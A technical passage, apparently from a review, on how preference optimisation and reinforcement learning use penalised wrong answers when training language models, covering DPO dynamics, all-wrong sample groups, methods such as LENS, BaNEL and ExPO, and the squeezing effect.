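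A formula in Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows how much further. Let π_w and π_l be the distributions of preferred and dispreferred answers in the dataset. If the two answers in each pair are drawn independently, DPO training that reaches its minimum ends at

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β)

With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so an answer twice as common among the preferred answers as among the dispreferred ones gains a factor of 1,024 over one equally common in both.

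Penalising the dispreferred answer also helps because the model uses the same parameters for both answers. On both AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised the probability of the dispreferred ones too, since the two answers to a prompt have much in common. This effect can't appear in a softmax with a separate logit for each answer. The penalty offsets the increase, although DPO also lowered the probability of the preferred answers on AlpacaFarm.

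### Mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

Tajwar and colleagues explain the benefits of both penalties and on-policy sampling by distinguishing mode-covering from mode-seeking objectives. Suppose training tries to move the model's distribution p toward a target q. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, Σ q log(q/p), which is large if the model gives too little probability to any answer that is likely under the target. The model therefore spreads its probability over all such answers, which makes the objective mode-covering. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence, Σ p log(p/q), an average over the model's own answers. This divergence is large if the model writes answers that are unlikely under the target, but it can be small even if the model omits some likely ones. The model can quickly concentrate on some of the good answers, which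 makes the objective mode-seeking.

In a softmax, one step changes the logit of answer v by

- η(q_v − p_v) for the forward divergence;
- ηp_v [log(q_v / p_v) + KL(p‖q)] for the reverse one.

Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.3 each, and their target probabilities are 0.2 and 0.01. A forward step changes their log-ratio by 0.19η and a reverse step changes it by 0.90η, so the reverse (mode-seeking) objective separates them almost five times as fast.

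However, the factor p_v makes the reverse step small for improbable answers. If both answers start at 0.01 instead, the forward step still changes their log-ratio by 0.19η, while the reverse step changes it by only 0.03η. Tajwar and colleagues' theorem about faster separation also assumes that the answers' probabilities are already above a minimum. Mode-seeking therefore doesn't explain why penalties helped most when good answers were rare.

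A DPO pair avoids this problem because it raises the preferred answer's logit by the full ηW, however improbable that answer is. For fixed pairs, Tajwar and colleagues prove only that some choice of dispreferred answers makes the gap grow at least as fast as it would without a penalty. The label "mode-seeking" describes DPO's end point better than its individual steps, since Pan and colleagues show that the final distribution above also minimises an objective built from reverse divergences.

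### Why fresh samples and penalties add up

Tajwar and colleagues also ran DPO and IPO on pairs sampled from the current model and ranked by a reward model or, in the bandit, by the true reward, which here peaked at the rare token. The table gives their reported averages at the end of training. A higher reward is better in the bandit, and a shorter answer is better in the other two tasks.

| Method | Uses penalties | Bandit reward | Min Length | Skew Length |
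|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO or DPO on fixed pairs | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| RWR on fresh samples | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO on fresh samples | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| IPO or DPO on fresh pairs | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Fresh pairs did best or tied for best on all three tasks. Some of the other differences are unreliable, because the spread around several of the length averages was as large as the averages. In Min Length, DPO also took less time with fresh pairs (0.4 hours) than with fixed pairs (1.3 hours).

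Tajwar and colleagues' explanation is that sampling covers the range of possible answers, while the penalty gets a stronger signal from each set of samples. The next table illustrates this with the four-answer example, showing the right answer's probability after each of four large steps (ηW = 1 throughout).

| Training | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise the likeliest wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
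| Pair the right answer with the original 0.55 answer | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Reward the right answer only | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Pair the right answer with the likeliest wrong answer | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.76 |

Training on a fixed pair does slightly worse than rewarding the right answer alone. It keeps penalising an answer that has almost disappeared and never penalises the 0.40 answer, which becomes the model's main mistake. An on-policy pair would probably include that mistake, because the model now writes it most often.

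Even the fresh penalty adds almost nothing in the first two steps because, as shown earlier, the average penalty on the model's own wrong answers has p/(1 − p) times the effect of a reward, where p is the success rate. With a single right answer, a pair has on average 1/(1 − p) times the effect of a reward, which is 1.01 times at a success rate of 0.01 and 2 times at 0.5. Pairing a right answer with an on-policy wrong one makes training work when p is small, but nearly all the improvement comes from the right answer until p has risen.

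Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for DPO when the preferred answers are fixed and the dispreferred ones are sampled from the current model. Gradients over the model's own samples average to zero, so when β is small, the penalties on dispreferred answers nearly cancel, leaving supervised fine-tuning with a small KL penalty.

### What later studies confirm and revise

Later work supports the advantage of fresh pairs, with conditions. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves this advantage for a simplified model. The coverage number C is large when the sampling model rarely writes the kinds of answer that the ideal model would. To bring the error down to ε, training on pairs from the starting model needs on the order of C/ε² pairs. On-policy DPO needs only the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), where R is an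 upper limit on how far the ideal model is from the starting one. With C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, training on the starting model's pairs needs 100,000 pairs and on-policy DPO needs about 5,000. Each round of on-policy training improves the coverage of the next, so poor coverage has its full effect only at the beginning.

In one experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the share of wins, corrected for length. Both runs used pairs, so the difference shows the value of fresh samples but does not measure the effect of penalising wrong answers.

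The advantage depends on how good the model already is. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice…?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds each, on either UltraFeedback's answers or the model's own. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives AlpacaEval scores in percent.

| Model | Start | Dataset | Own | Dataset, then dataset | Dataset, then own | Own, then own |
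|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 learned most from its own answers. Zephyr, which started much lower, needed a round on the dataset first, and Phi-2 barely improved with either source. Sun and colleagues explain that a weak model rarely writes answers good enough to learn from. They propose having the preference model compare the model's own answers with the dataset's, then training on whichever source wins more often. This test picked the better source in eight of the nine cases.

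Whether on-policy or off-policy data works better also depends on the task. According to *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy DPO is better for mathematics and coding, while off-policy DPO is about 3% better for creative writing and personal recommendations. The paper proposes mixing the two kinds of data.

Pan and colleagues found more direct evidence against the importance of the negative sample. They ranked five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt with a reward model and ran DPO on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that scored 12.7% on AlpacaEval before this training. When the best answer was preferred, the final score was between 33.6% and 36.5%, whichever of the other four was dispreferred. When the worst answer was dispreferred, improving the preferred answer raised the final score from 25.8% to 36.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on the best answers, with no negative samples, reached 35.8%.

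This is hard to reconcile with the large advantage that Tajwar and colleagues found for DPO on the same collection. The most likely explanation is the quality of the positive samples. If the preferred answers are far better than anything the model writes, imitating them achieves most of the possible improvement, and there is less to gain from going beyond the data. The source of a negative sample also seems to matter more than how bad it is. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of pairs whose dispreferred answers came from the model itself, the score rose from 34.5% to 39.4%.

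### Where the right answer comes from

A preference pair needs a better answer as well as a worse one, and graded rewards make such pairs easy to find. In the bandit problem, ten copies of token 70 are less than a billionth as probable as ten copies of token 15, so the model would never write the ideal answer at first. But almost any two samples differ in reward, and training can move the model toward the better one.

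An automatic check of a mathematical answer gives no such direction. If the success rate is 0.01, two samples from the model form a right-and-wrong pair only about 2% of the time. Kim and colleagues' proof has the same limitation, since even on-policy DPO needs a first batch of about C pairs before it can start to improve. They analyse a method that avoids this by drawing half the samples from a distribution designed in advance to cover every kind of answer. Designing that distribution involves a calculation over all possible prompts and answers, which is infeasible for real text.

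The usual alternative is to take the right answer from a person or a stronger model. This brings back the sudden overshooting described earlier, because training pushes up an answer the model would almost never write as hard as it pushes up a familiar one. Pairs also add a problem of their own if the preferred answers all come from one source and the dispreferred ones from another, because the two sets then differ in style and length as well as in correctness. The exponent of 1/β in Pan and colleagues' formula amplifies all these differences, so the model may learn to imitate the style of the preferred answers without learning to solve the problem.

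## Prompts on which every sampled answer is wrong

A preference pair needs a right answer, and on a hard prompt the model may not produce one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G answers in a group are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The table gives this probability for three group sizes, and the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one right answer.

| Success rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers | Attempts for a 95% chance |
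|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 5 |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | 29 |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 2,995 |

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that GRPO learns nothing from a group of sampled answers that are all wrong, because every advantage is zero. Updates from other prompts can still change the model's answers to this one. If the loss includes a KL penalty, the penalty still applies to this prompt, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it can make the model worse by pulling it back toward the reference model.

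The answers sampled for a problem, called a group, are often all wrong. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics, sampling 16 answers per problem. About 45% of the groups were all wrong early in training, and about 35% still were at the end. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems for which no sampled answer was right and the model's relative performance. The correlation doesn't show that all-wrong groups hold a model back, since a weaker model would have more of them anyway.

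### Equal penalties and graded penalties

The simplest way to use a group in which every answer is wrong is to change its baseline. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO that replaces the group's average with 0.1, so every wrong answer gets a negative weight. But equal penalties are mostly noise when right answers are this rare, and Xiong and colleagues found that full penalties were harmful.

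Small penalties can do harm too. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems it initially solved less than 20% of the time, sampling eight answers per problem. They used ordinary GRPO when a group contained a right answer. When every answer was wrong, they compared a penalty of 0.1 for each answer with graded penalties between 0 and 1. The graded penalty was largest for answers where the model's uncertainty about the next token was concentrated in the first fifth of the text. They chose this measure because such failures were more common on problems the model solved soon afterwards.

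On AIME 2024, GRPO scored 28.3% on a single attempt and 70.0% at Pass@256. Graded penalties raised these to 29.9% and 80.0%. With equal penalties, the single-attempt score was about 20 points lower than with graded ones, close to the untrained model's 8.6%. An equal penalty of only 0.1 on all-wrong groups erased most of what GRPO learned from the mixed groups.

Noise alone can't explain this difference, because graded penalties are larger on average than the equal penalty that did so much damage. One answer in each group always gets the full graded penalty of 1, so the average is at least 0.125 per answer. Either the grading carries real information about which failures to avoid, or chance played a large part. Zhu, Liu and colleagues repeated the evaluations but not the training runs, and the ten-point gain at Pass@256 is three problems out of 30. They caution that early uncertainty may not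 identify useful failures when the model rarely comes near a right answer. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the results were mixed, and graded penalties lowered scores on AIME 2025.

### Penalising confident mistakes more

Feng and colleagues use the statistics of classification to derive a different grading. Their method, LENS (likelihood estimation with negative samples), treats the language model as if it also classified its own answers as right or wrong.

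Suppose a question has six possible answers, of which A and B are right. An ideal model would give A and B a probability of 1/2 each and the others zero. Dividing these probabilities by D = 1/2 gives 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, which is exactly the probability that the answer is right. In general, D is one divided by the number of right answers. Feng and colleagues apply the same division to the model in training, and read π(y)/D as its estimate of the chance that answer y is right. They then fit this estimate to the checker's verdicts by maximum likelihood. With r = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each answer contributes

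r log[π(y)/D] + (1 − r) log[1 − π(y)/D]

The gradient of the first part is the gradient of log π(y), so a right answer has a weight of 1, as in REINFORCE. Differentiating the second part gives −1/(D − π(y)) times the gradient of π(y), and the gradient of π(y) is π(y) times the gradient of log π(y). A wrong answer therefore has the weight

−π(y) / (D − π(y))

The penalty is close to zero for a wrong answer the model thinks unlikely, and grows without limit as π(y) approaches D.

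In the earlier example with one right answer at 0.01 and wrong ones at 0.55, 0.40 and 0.04, D is 1 and the three penalties are 1.22, 0.67 and 0.04. The average wrong sample then raises the right answer's log-probability by 0.050η, compared with 0.015η under equal penalties. The grading helps because only the penalty on the most likely wrong answer raises the right answer's probability. A single right sample still raises the right answer's log-probability by about as much as 29 wrong ones.

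The derivation also assumes that the ideal model gives all right answers the same probability. An appendix to the paper instead considers an ideal model that keeps right answers in their current proportions. Every wrong answer then gets a weight of −p/(1 − p), which is zero when the model has no right answers. Maximum likelihood alone therefore doesn't imply that all-wrong groups should produce an update.

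The probability of a whole solution is tiny and depends mostly on its length, so LENS uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. D is unknown when every answer in a group is wrong, so LENS sets it to twice the largest of these means. It then divides the penalties by the group size, subtracts the group's average, and multiplies the result by 0.25.

Subtracting the average gives the less confident wrong answers a positive weight. In a group of 16 where half the answers have a mean token probability of 0.90 and half have 0.80, the more confident half gets a weight of −0.0016 and the other half +0.0016. LENS therefore moves probability from confident mistakes to less confident ones. These weights are very small compared with those in GRPO, which gives each wrong answer a weight of −0.26 when one answer in 16 is right.

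The table gives accuracy in percent on the MATH test set, averaged over two training runs.

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 54.1 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LENS | 56.6 | 75.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Base | GRPO | 67.1 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Base | LENS | 68.6 | 84.4 |

The gains were largest on the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. LENS also changes the weights of wrong answers in mixed groups, so Feng and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Llama, using a different set of training problems. GRPO scored 56.9% on a single attempt. Changing only the mixed groups gave 57.4%, changing only the all-wrong groups gave 58.1%, and changing both gave 58.6%. This is the most direct evidence that all-wrong groups can be useful, but it comes from one run per method, and the weights involved were very small.

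LENS penalises confident mistakes most, whereas the graded penalties of Zhu, Liu and colleagues are largest for answers that began in relative uncertainty. Both papers report gains despite this disagreement, which makes either theory harder to credit. Spreading probability more widely does not seem to be enough either. When Lee, Amos and Fanti (2025), in *BaNEL*, raised the sampling temperature on a problem with a success rate below about 0.1%, the answers became more varied but the success rate did not rise significantly.

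### Learning what failures have in common

BaNEL, short for Bayesian negative evidence learning, is a method for problems so hard that a model may never see a right answer, and on which each check is expensive. It works in rounds:

1. The model writes a batch of answers, and a checker marks them all wrong.
2. A second model trains on these failures until it predicts them well.
3. The first model writes more answers than it needs. The program ranks each new answer x by the ratio π(x)/φ(x), where φ is the second model, and keeps those with the highest ratios. These are the answers least like the earlier failures.
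4. The checker marks the kept answers. If all are wrong, the first model returns to its original parameters and trains to imitate them, and the second model trains on them as new failures.

BaNEL raises the probability of failures that look unlike previous failures, and never lowers an answer's probability directly. Its results therefore don't contradict the claim that lowering the probability of wrong answers teaches a model little.

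If a round rejects a share q of the model's answers and none of those is right, the success rate rises from p to p/(1 − q), so rejecting 90% of answers multiplies it by ten. Lee and colleagues show that the filter helps as long as rejected answers are right less often than average.

Researchers tested BaNEL on two tasks with small purpose-built models, allowing about 7,500 checks in each. In one, a model trained to draw handwritten zeros had to produce a six that exactly matched one of 50,000 target images. In the other, a model had to write addition questions that a well-trained calculator model would get wrong. The researchers removed every success from the training data. The table shows the best success rate each method reached, averaged over five runs. Random network distillation is an older method that rewards unfamiliar outputs.

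| Task | Before | Random network distillation | BaNEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a six | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Find a failing addition | 0.04% | 0.08% | 11.1% |
| The same, with leading zeros banned | 0.04% | 0.05% | 2.9% |

The first gain is 13,500-fold, but the model would still need about 10²¹ attempts to draw a six. The 278-fold gain on addition is more useful because BaNEL's questions showed that the calculator model is weak on numbers with leading zeros and sums with long chains of carried digits. A simple script that used either pattern then made the calculator model answer wrongly over 99% of the time.

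The filter can't account for most of that gain. On the addition task it kept 250 of every 258 answers, which could raise the success rate at most 2.6-fold over 30 rounds. The rest must have come from imitation. A model that imitates unusual questions apparently learns to write even more unusual ones.

Lee and colleagues also tested BaNEL on six grade-school mathematics problems that a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct solved 0.01% to 0.3% of the time. BaNEL reached a higher success rate than random network distillation on four of them, matched it on one using about a sixth as many checks, and did worse on one. On most of these problems, though, 7,680 ordinary attempts would probably have included a right answer, which normal training could have rewarded.

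The success rates also tended to peak and then fall, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell when to stop without right answers. The method needs a lot of computation. In the drawing task, it did worse than random network distillation when the second model trained for fewer than ten passes over the failures.

### When errors share a structure

Wrong answers can teach a model more when they have something in common. BaNEL uses a second model that, once it learns the common feature, can reject thousands of answers without running the checker on them. Lee and Fanti (2025) argue in *Learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems* that on most tasks that require intelligence, failures follow patterns that distinguish them from successes.

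The patterns also have to be absent from the right answers, which is difficult to learn from failures alone. With unlimited data, the ratio π(x)/φ(x) would separate the two perfectly, because it would be 1 − p for every wrong answer and infinite for every right one. But with 250 failures and a success rate of 0.01%, the second model learns what the first model usually writes. A high ratio then means that an answer is unusual, so BaNEL relies on the assumption that right answers are unusual too.

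Rejecting answers that resemble failed ones was likely to work on the addition task, because the calculator model had been trained on ordinary sums and failed on unusual ones. But a correct proof or calculation may differ from the failed attempts at only one step, and this approach would then discard correct algebra along with the mistake. It also fails if the errors are unrelated, as when a model guesses a different number each time.

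### Getting a right answer from a known result

The alternative is to make right answers more common before relying on the model's own samples. Many training problems come with a final answer but no worked solution. In ExPO (self-explanation policy optimization), Zhou and colleagues show the model both the question and the correct answer, ask it to explain how to get there, and train on the explanation as a positive sample.

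When every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, a good positive sample to train on should already be fairly probable under the current model, and its reasoning should make the correct answer more likely than the model's usual reasoning does. The sample's probability matters because a small reward step raises a rare answer's probability by a large percentage but a tiny absolute amount. Rewarding an expert's solution that the model would almost never write therefore barely changes the success rate.

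Showing a model the correct answer can make it use good approaches more often. Suppose a model uses a poor approach 99% of the time, which succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and a good approach 1% of the time, which succeeds half the time. It then succeeds on 0.6% of attempts, and 83% of those successes use the good approach. If the model's explanations of a known answer resembled these successes, the good approach would go from 1% of samples to 83%. Real models only approximate this, and may instead write plausible text that reaches the given answer without justifying it.

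ExPO can supply the preferred answers for DPO, or it can add β log π(explanation and answer | question) to the GRPO objective. The added term still has a gradient when every sampled answer is wrong. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the two hardest levels of MATH.

| Training | Attempts | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 39% | 2% |
| GRPO with expert solutions | 4 | 65% | 12% |
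| GRPO with self-explanations | 4 | 76% | 23% |

The trained model solved more level 5 problems in four attempts than the original did in 128, so the method did more than make existing successes more frequent. But the GRPO baseline looks weak. Across all five levels, it averages about 50% at Pass@4, while the version with self-explanations averages about 69%. Feng and colleagues reached 77% on the same test with plain GRPO and the base version of the same model, although they trained on additional problems. The advantage over a stronger baseline could be much smaller.

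Self-explanations usually beat expert solutions in DPO as well. On MATH, Qwen scored 54.3% at Pass@4 with self-explanations and 43.7% with expert solutions when both came from a fixed set. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with regularly refreshed samples, which scored 50.2% with self-explanations and 53.6% with expert solutions. Zhou and colleagues also describe a limit of their method, which is that a problem is probably too hard for reinforcement learning if the model can't give better reasoning even when it knows the answer.

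### Preparing the model with varied solutions

In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) prepare the model on easier problems during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They teach it several correct ways to solve each problem, so that when one approach is penalised, probability can move to other good ones.

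Their theorem concerns a single update with advantage A on one token. In the first case, the model gives that token a probability of 1 − ε, and in the second, N tokens share nearly all the probability equally. The token's probability changes by approximately

- ηAε² when the model strongly prefers that token;
- ηA(1/N)(1 − 1/N) when N tokens are equally likely.

The change is only 0.0001ηA for a model that is certain of its next step (ε = 0.01), so rewards and penalties hardly affect it. For a model with several options (N = 4), the change is 0.19ηA. The change shrinks again as N grows beyond 2, which RRV and colleagues say keeps the model from committing to one approach too soon.

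A second result states that a negative update moves the lost probability mainly to the other N − 1 likely tokens. If four tokens have a probability of 0.24 each and thousands of rare ones share the remaining 0.04, a small penalty on one of the four moves about 99.8% of its lost probability to the other three. This redistribution makes penalties unhelpful when the likely alternatives are wrong. Mid-training aims to make those alternatives the first steps of valid solutions.

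RRV and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generate solutions to 7,112 grade-school problems. Each prompt asked for a particular strategy from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backward. A checker removed the wrong solutions, and a reward model picked the one that best followed each strategy. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1 to 64 solutions per problem, then trained it with GRPO on harder problems. The table gives average scores in percent over six mathematics tests.

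| Preparation | Pass@64 before GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO | Pass@64 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 16.9 | 44.2 |
| 8 solutions per problem | 46.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 |
| 16 solutions per problem | 47.7 | 18.4 | 48.1 |
| 64 solutions per problem | 48.2 | 17.9 | 47.6 |

Compared with GRPO alone, the best preparation for each test raised Pass@64 by 2.3 to 6.6 points, with the largest gain on AIME 2025. Much of the average gain came from avoiding a loss. GRPO lowered the unprepared model's Pass@64 by 2.1 points, while the model prepared with 16 solutions gained 0.4. Preparation with eight or fewer solutions didn't help. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mid-training lowered the average Pass@64 before reinforcement learning, and the later gains were less consistent.

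Correctness mattered as well as variety. When RRV and colleagues mid-trained the model on varied solutions with wrong final answers, it ended up worse than with GRPO alone on all six tests. The theory predicts that mid-training makes penalties more useful, but they didn't test negative-only training after it.

### What each approach requires

Two further remedies rely on outside help. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds hints to hard prompts during training so that some samples succeed. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) starts from a method in which a stronger teacher model scores the student's tokens. On all-wrong prompts, these scores were mostly negative and did not guide the student toward a solution, so the paper adds training on the teacher's correct solutions.

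| Approach | What it needs | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| More samples | About 1/p attempts for each right answer | The success rate is far below one in 1,000, or checks are expensive |
| ExPO | The correct final answer | The model can't explain the answer, or invents a faulty explanation |
| Stronger teacher | Correct solutions from a better model | No better model exists, or the student finds its solutions too improbable |
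| Mid-training | Related problems that the model can already solve | The easier problems don't teach the methods that the harder ones need |
| BaNEL | Errors with patterns that right answers lack, and a second model | Right answers look much like failures |
| LENS and other graded penalties | Confidence or uncertainty that indicates which failures to avoid | The model is equally confident in all its mistakes |

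The first four approaches end by rewarding a right answer. They are the safer choice for most mathematics training, because the final answer is usually known. Learning from failures alone matters more for open problems, where nobody can supply an answer or a better teacher.

### What would show that negatives are enough

A convincing test would start with prompts whose success rates are near zero. Sixty-four failed attempts don't show this, since a model with a 1% success rate fails 64 times in a row about half the time and may then succeed on the next test without having learned anything. In one of the runs that Zhu, Liu and colleagues studied, about 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved with 64 attempts each, but 116 went from solved to unsolved. Ten thousand failures in a row would put the success rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence.

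The training would also have to exclude right answers on every prompt, because what a model learns from right answers to one problem can carry over to others. A control run with the same penalties shuffled among the wrong answers would show whether the choice of penalties matters or whether any disturbance has the same effect. The experimenters would need to fix the stopping point in advance and repeat the training several times. The success rate would have to rise far enough for ordinary sampling to find right answers. At a rate of 5%, for example, a group of eight samples contains at least one right answer about a third of the time.

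BaNEL's addition experiment comes closest. The success rate rose from 0.04% to an average of 11% over five runs, without any successes being used in training. However, that average is taken over each run's best round, and the experiment used a toy problem on which unusual answers were likely to be right. No comparable result exists for training that only lowers the probability of wrong answers. Such training failed with both models in Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, although the penalties in those runs were very small.

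## When pushing down a wrong answer also lowers the right one

Once training has a right answer to reward, it no longer needs penalties to find one by elimination, but penalties can still make that answer less likely. Penalising a very improbable wrong answer can take probability away from the right one, and penalising a wrong answer that closely resembles the right one can lower the probability of both. Both problems get worse when training keeps penalising the same set of old answers.

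### Penalising an answer the model hardly ever writes

Suppose a model gives a wrong default answer 70% of the time, the right answer 25%, a second wrong answer 4.9%, and a third 0.1%. The table shows the effect of one large step (η = 1) in a plain softmax.

| Step | Default answer (wrong) | Right answer | 4.9% answer | 0.1% answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0% | 25.0% | 4.9% | 0.10% | 0.75 |
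| Penalise the default answer | 58.1% | 36.0% | 5.8% | 0.11% | 0.86 |
| Penalise the 0.1% answer | 79.1% | 18.0% | 2.9% | 0.02% | 0.60 |
| Reward the right answer | 37.6% | 57.2% | 5.0% | 0.11% | 0.85 |
| Reward the right answer and penalise the 0.1% answer | 49.0% | 47.6% | 3.4% | 0.03% | 0.82 |

Penalising the 0.1% answer lowers its probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the default answer gains nine points, nearly all of them from the right answer and the 4.9% answer. The penalty raises the default answer's logit by 0.70 and the right answer's by only 0.25. Because the penalised answer had almost no probability to lose, the default answer can gain only if the other answers lose. Four more penalties on the same answer would leave the right answer at 0.9% and the default answer at 99%.

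Ren (2025) calls this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that builds on earlier work with Danica Sutherland. The effect is stronger when the model's probability is more concentrated and when the penalised answer is less probable. The earlier formula for a small step explains both conditions. When the penalised answer has almost no probability, another answer gains only if its probability exceeds Σπ², the sum of the squared probabilities. Here that sum is 0.55, so only the default answer gains.

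Rewarding the right answer while penalising the wrong one keeps the right answer's probability from falling, but it rises less than with the reward alone, reaching 47.6% instead of 57.2%.

### Why penalties sometimes concentrate probability and sometimes spread it

Ren summarises the cumulative effect as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite". In a small experiment, a model learned to predict each token from the one before it, using sequences drawn uniformly at random from 16 tokens. Rewarding one set of sequences made the model's predictions flatter, but rewarding one set and penalising another of equal length made them more peaked.

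This seems to contradict the finding of Zhu and colleagues that negative-only training keeps entropy high. The source of the samples can explain the difference. If the samples come from a distribution μ, penalising all of them changes the logit of answer v, on average, by

η(π_v − μ_v)

and rewarding all of them does the opposite. This is the push away from the sampled distribution described earlier. With 16 equally common tokens, μ_v is 0.0625. Penalties then raise the logit of a token with a probability of 0.30 by 0.24η and lower that of a token with a probability of 0.01 by 0.05η, so the predictions become more peaked. Rewards flatten them because the data are flat.

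When the model supplies its own samples, μ equals π and the average push is zero. The model in the table would sample the default answer 700 times as often as the 0.1% answer, so the frequent penalties on the default, which spread probability, balance the rare penalties on improbable answers, which concentrate it. Ren's rule therefore applies to fixed data that are more varied than the model's own output, but not to on-policy training.

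Even for fixed data, the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rewards and penalties cancel on average when both sets of sequences come from the same uniform distribution. Chance differences between the two sets must have started the concentration, although squeezing may have amplified it.

### What remains of the squeeze in a DPO pair

In a plain softmax, a DPO update's reward for the preferred answer and penalty for the dispreferred one cancel for every answer outside the pair, so the default answer's logit doesn't rise. Ren points out that in a language model they cancel completely only where the preceding text is the same in both answers. Once the answers diverge, each later token of the dispreferred answer is penalised in a context that the preferred answer doesn't share. No reward offsets the penalty there, and its effects can spread to similar contexts.

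To look for the effect, Ren fine-tuned a model for ten passes over the data and then switched to DPO. The probability of most tracked answers fell much faster than under fine-tuning, and the preferred answers declined too. Even random strings of words absent from training lost probability. The lost probability went to the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred answer, whether or not the result was grammatical. Ren connects this with the known tendency of models trained this way to get stuck repeating a phrase.

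*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives". In pairs with easy negatives, the loss is already small, but DPO often doesn't reduce the penalty enough. The DPO weight has a related weakness at the start of training, when it is β/2 for every pair, even if the model would almost never write the dispreferred answer. The weight starts there because it depends on how far the two answers' probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

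Ren's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the dispreferred answers before DPO, so that DPO penalises answers that are already fairly probable under the model. Ren had ChatGPT and Claude compare the resulting model with one fine-tuned on preferred answers only.

| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
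| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra fine-tuning made the model slightly worse before DPO but better after it, though the judges disagreed about how much better. Both models still sometimes produced repetitive text. Ren also warns against using the method when the dispreferred answers contain harmful material, because the model would first learn to write it.

### When the two answers are too much alike

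Squeezing mostly helps the likeliest output at the expense of everything else. A preferred answer can also lose probability because it resembles the answer it is paired with. This can't happen in a plain softmax, where a small DPO step changes the preferred answer's log-probability by

ηW(1 − π_w + π_l)

Here W is the weight of the pair, and π_w and π_l are the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers. The expression is always positive, and the preferred answer gains probability even after a large step. If that answer loses probability in a real model, the cause must be parameters that the answers share.

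*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls the underlying problem gradient entanglement. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters by ηW(g_w − g_l), so for a small step

- log π_w changes by ηW(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l);
- log π_l changes by ηW(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²).

The dot product g_w·g_l is large when the same parameter changes would make both answers more probable. If it exceeds ‖g_w‖², both answers lose probability, and if it exceeds ‖g_l‖², both gain. It can never exceed both squared norms. If it is smaller than both, the preferred answer becomes more probable and the dispreferred one less. The loss improves in all three cases because it depends only on the gap between the answers' log-probabilities.

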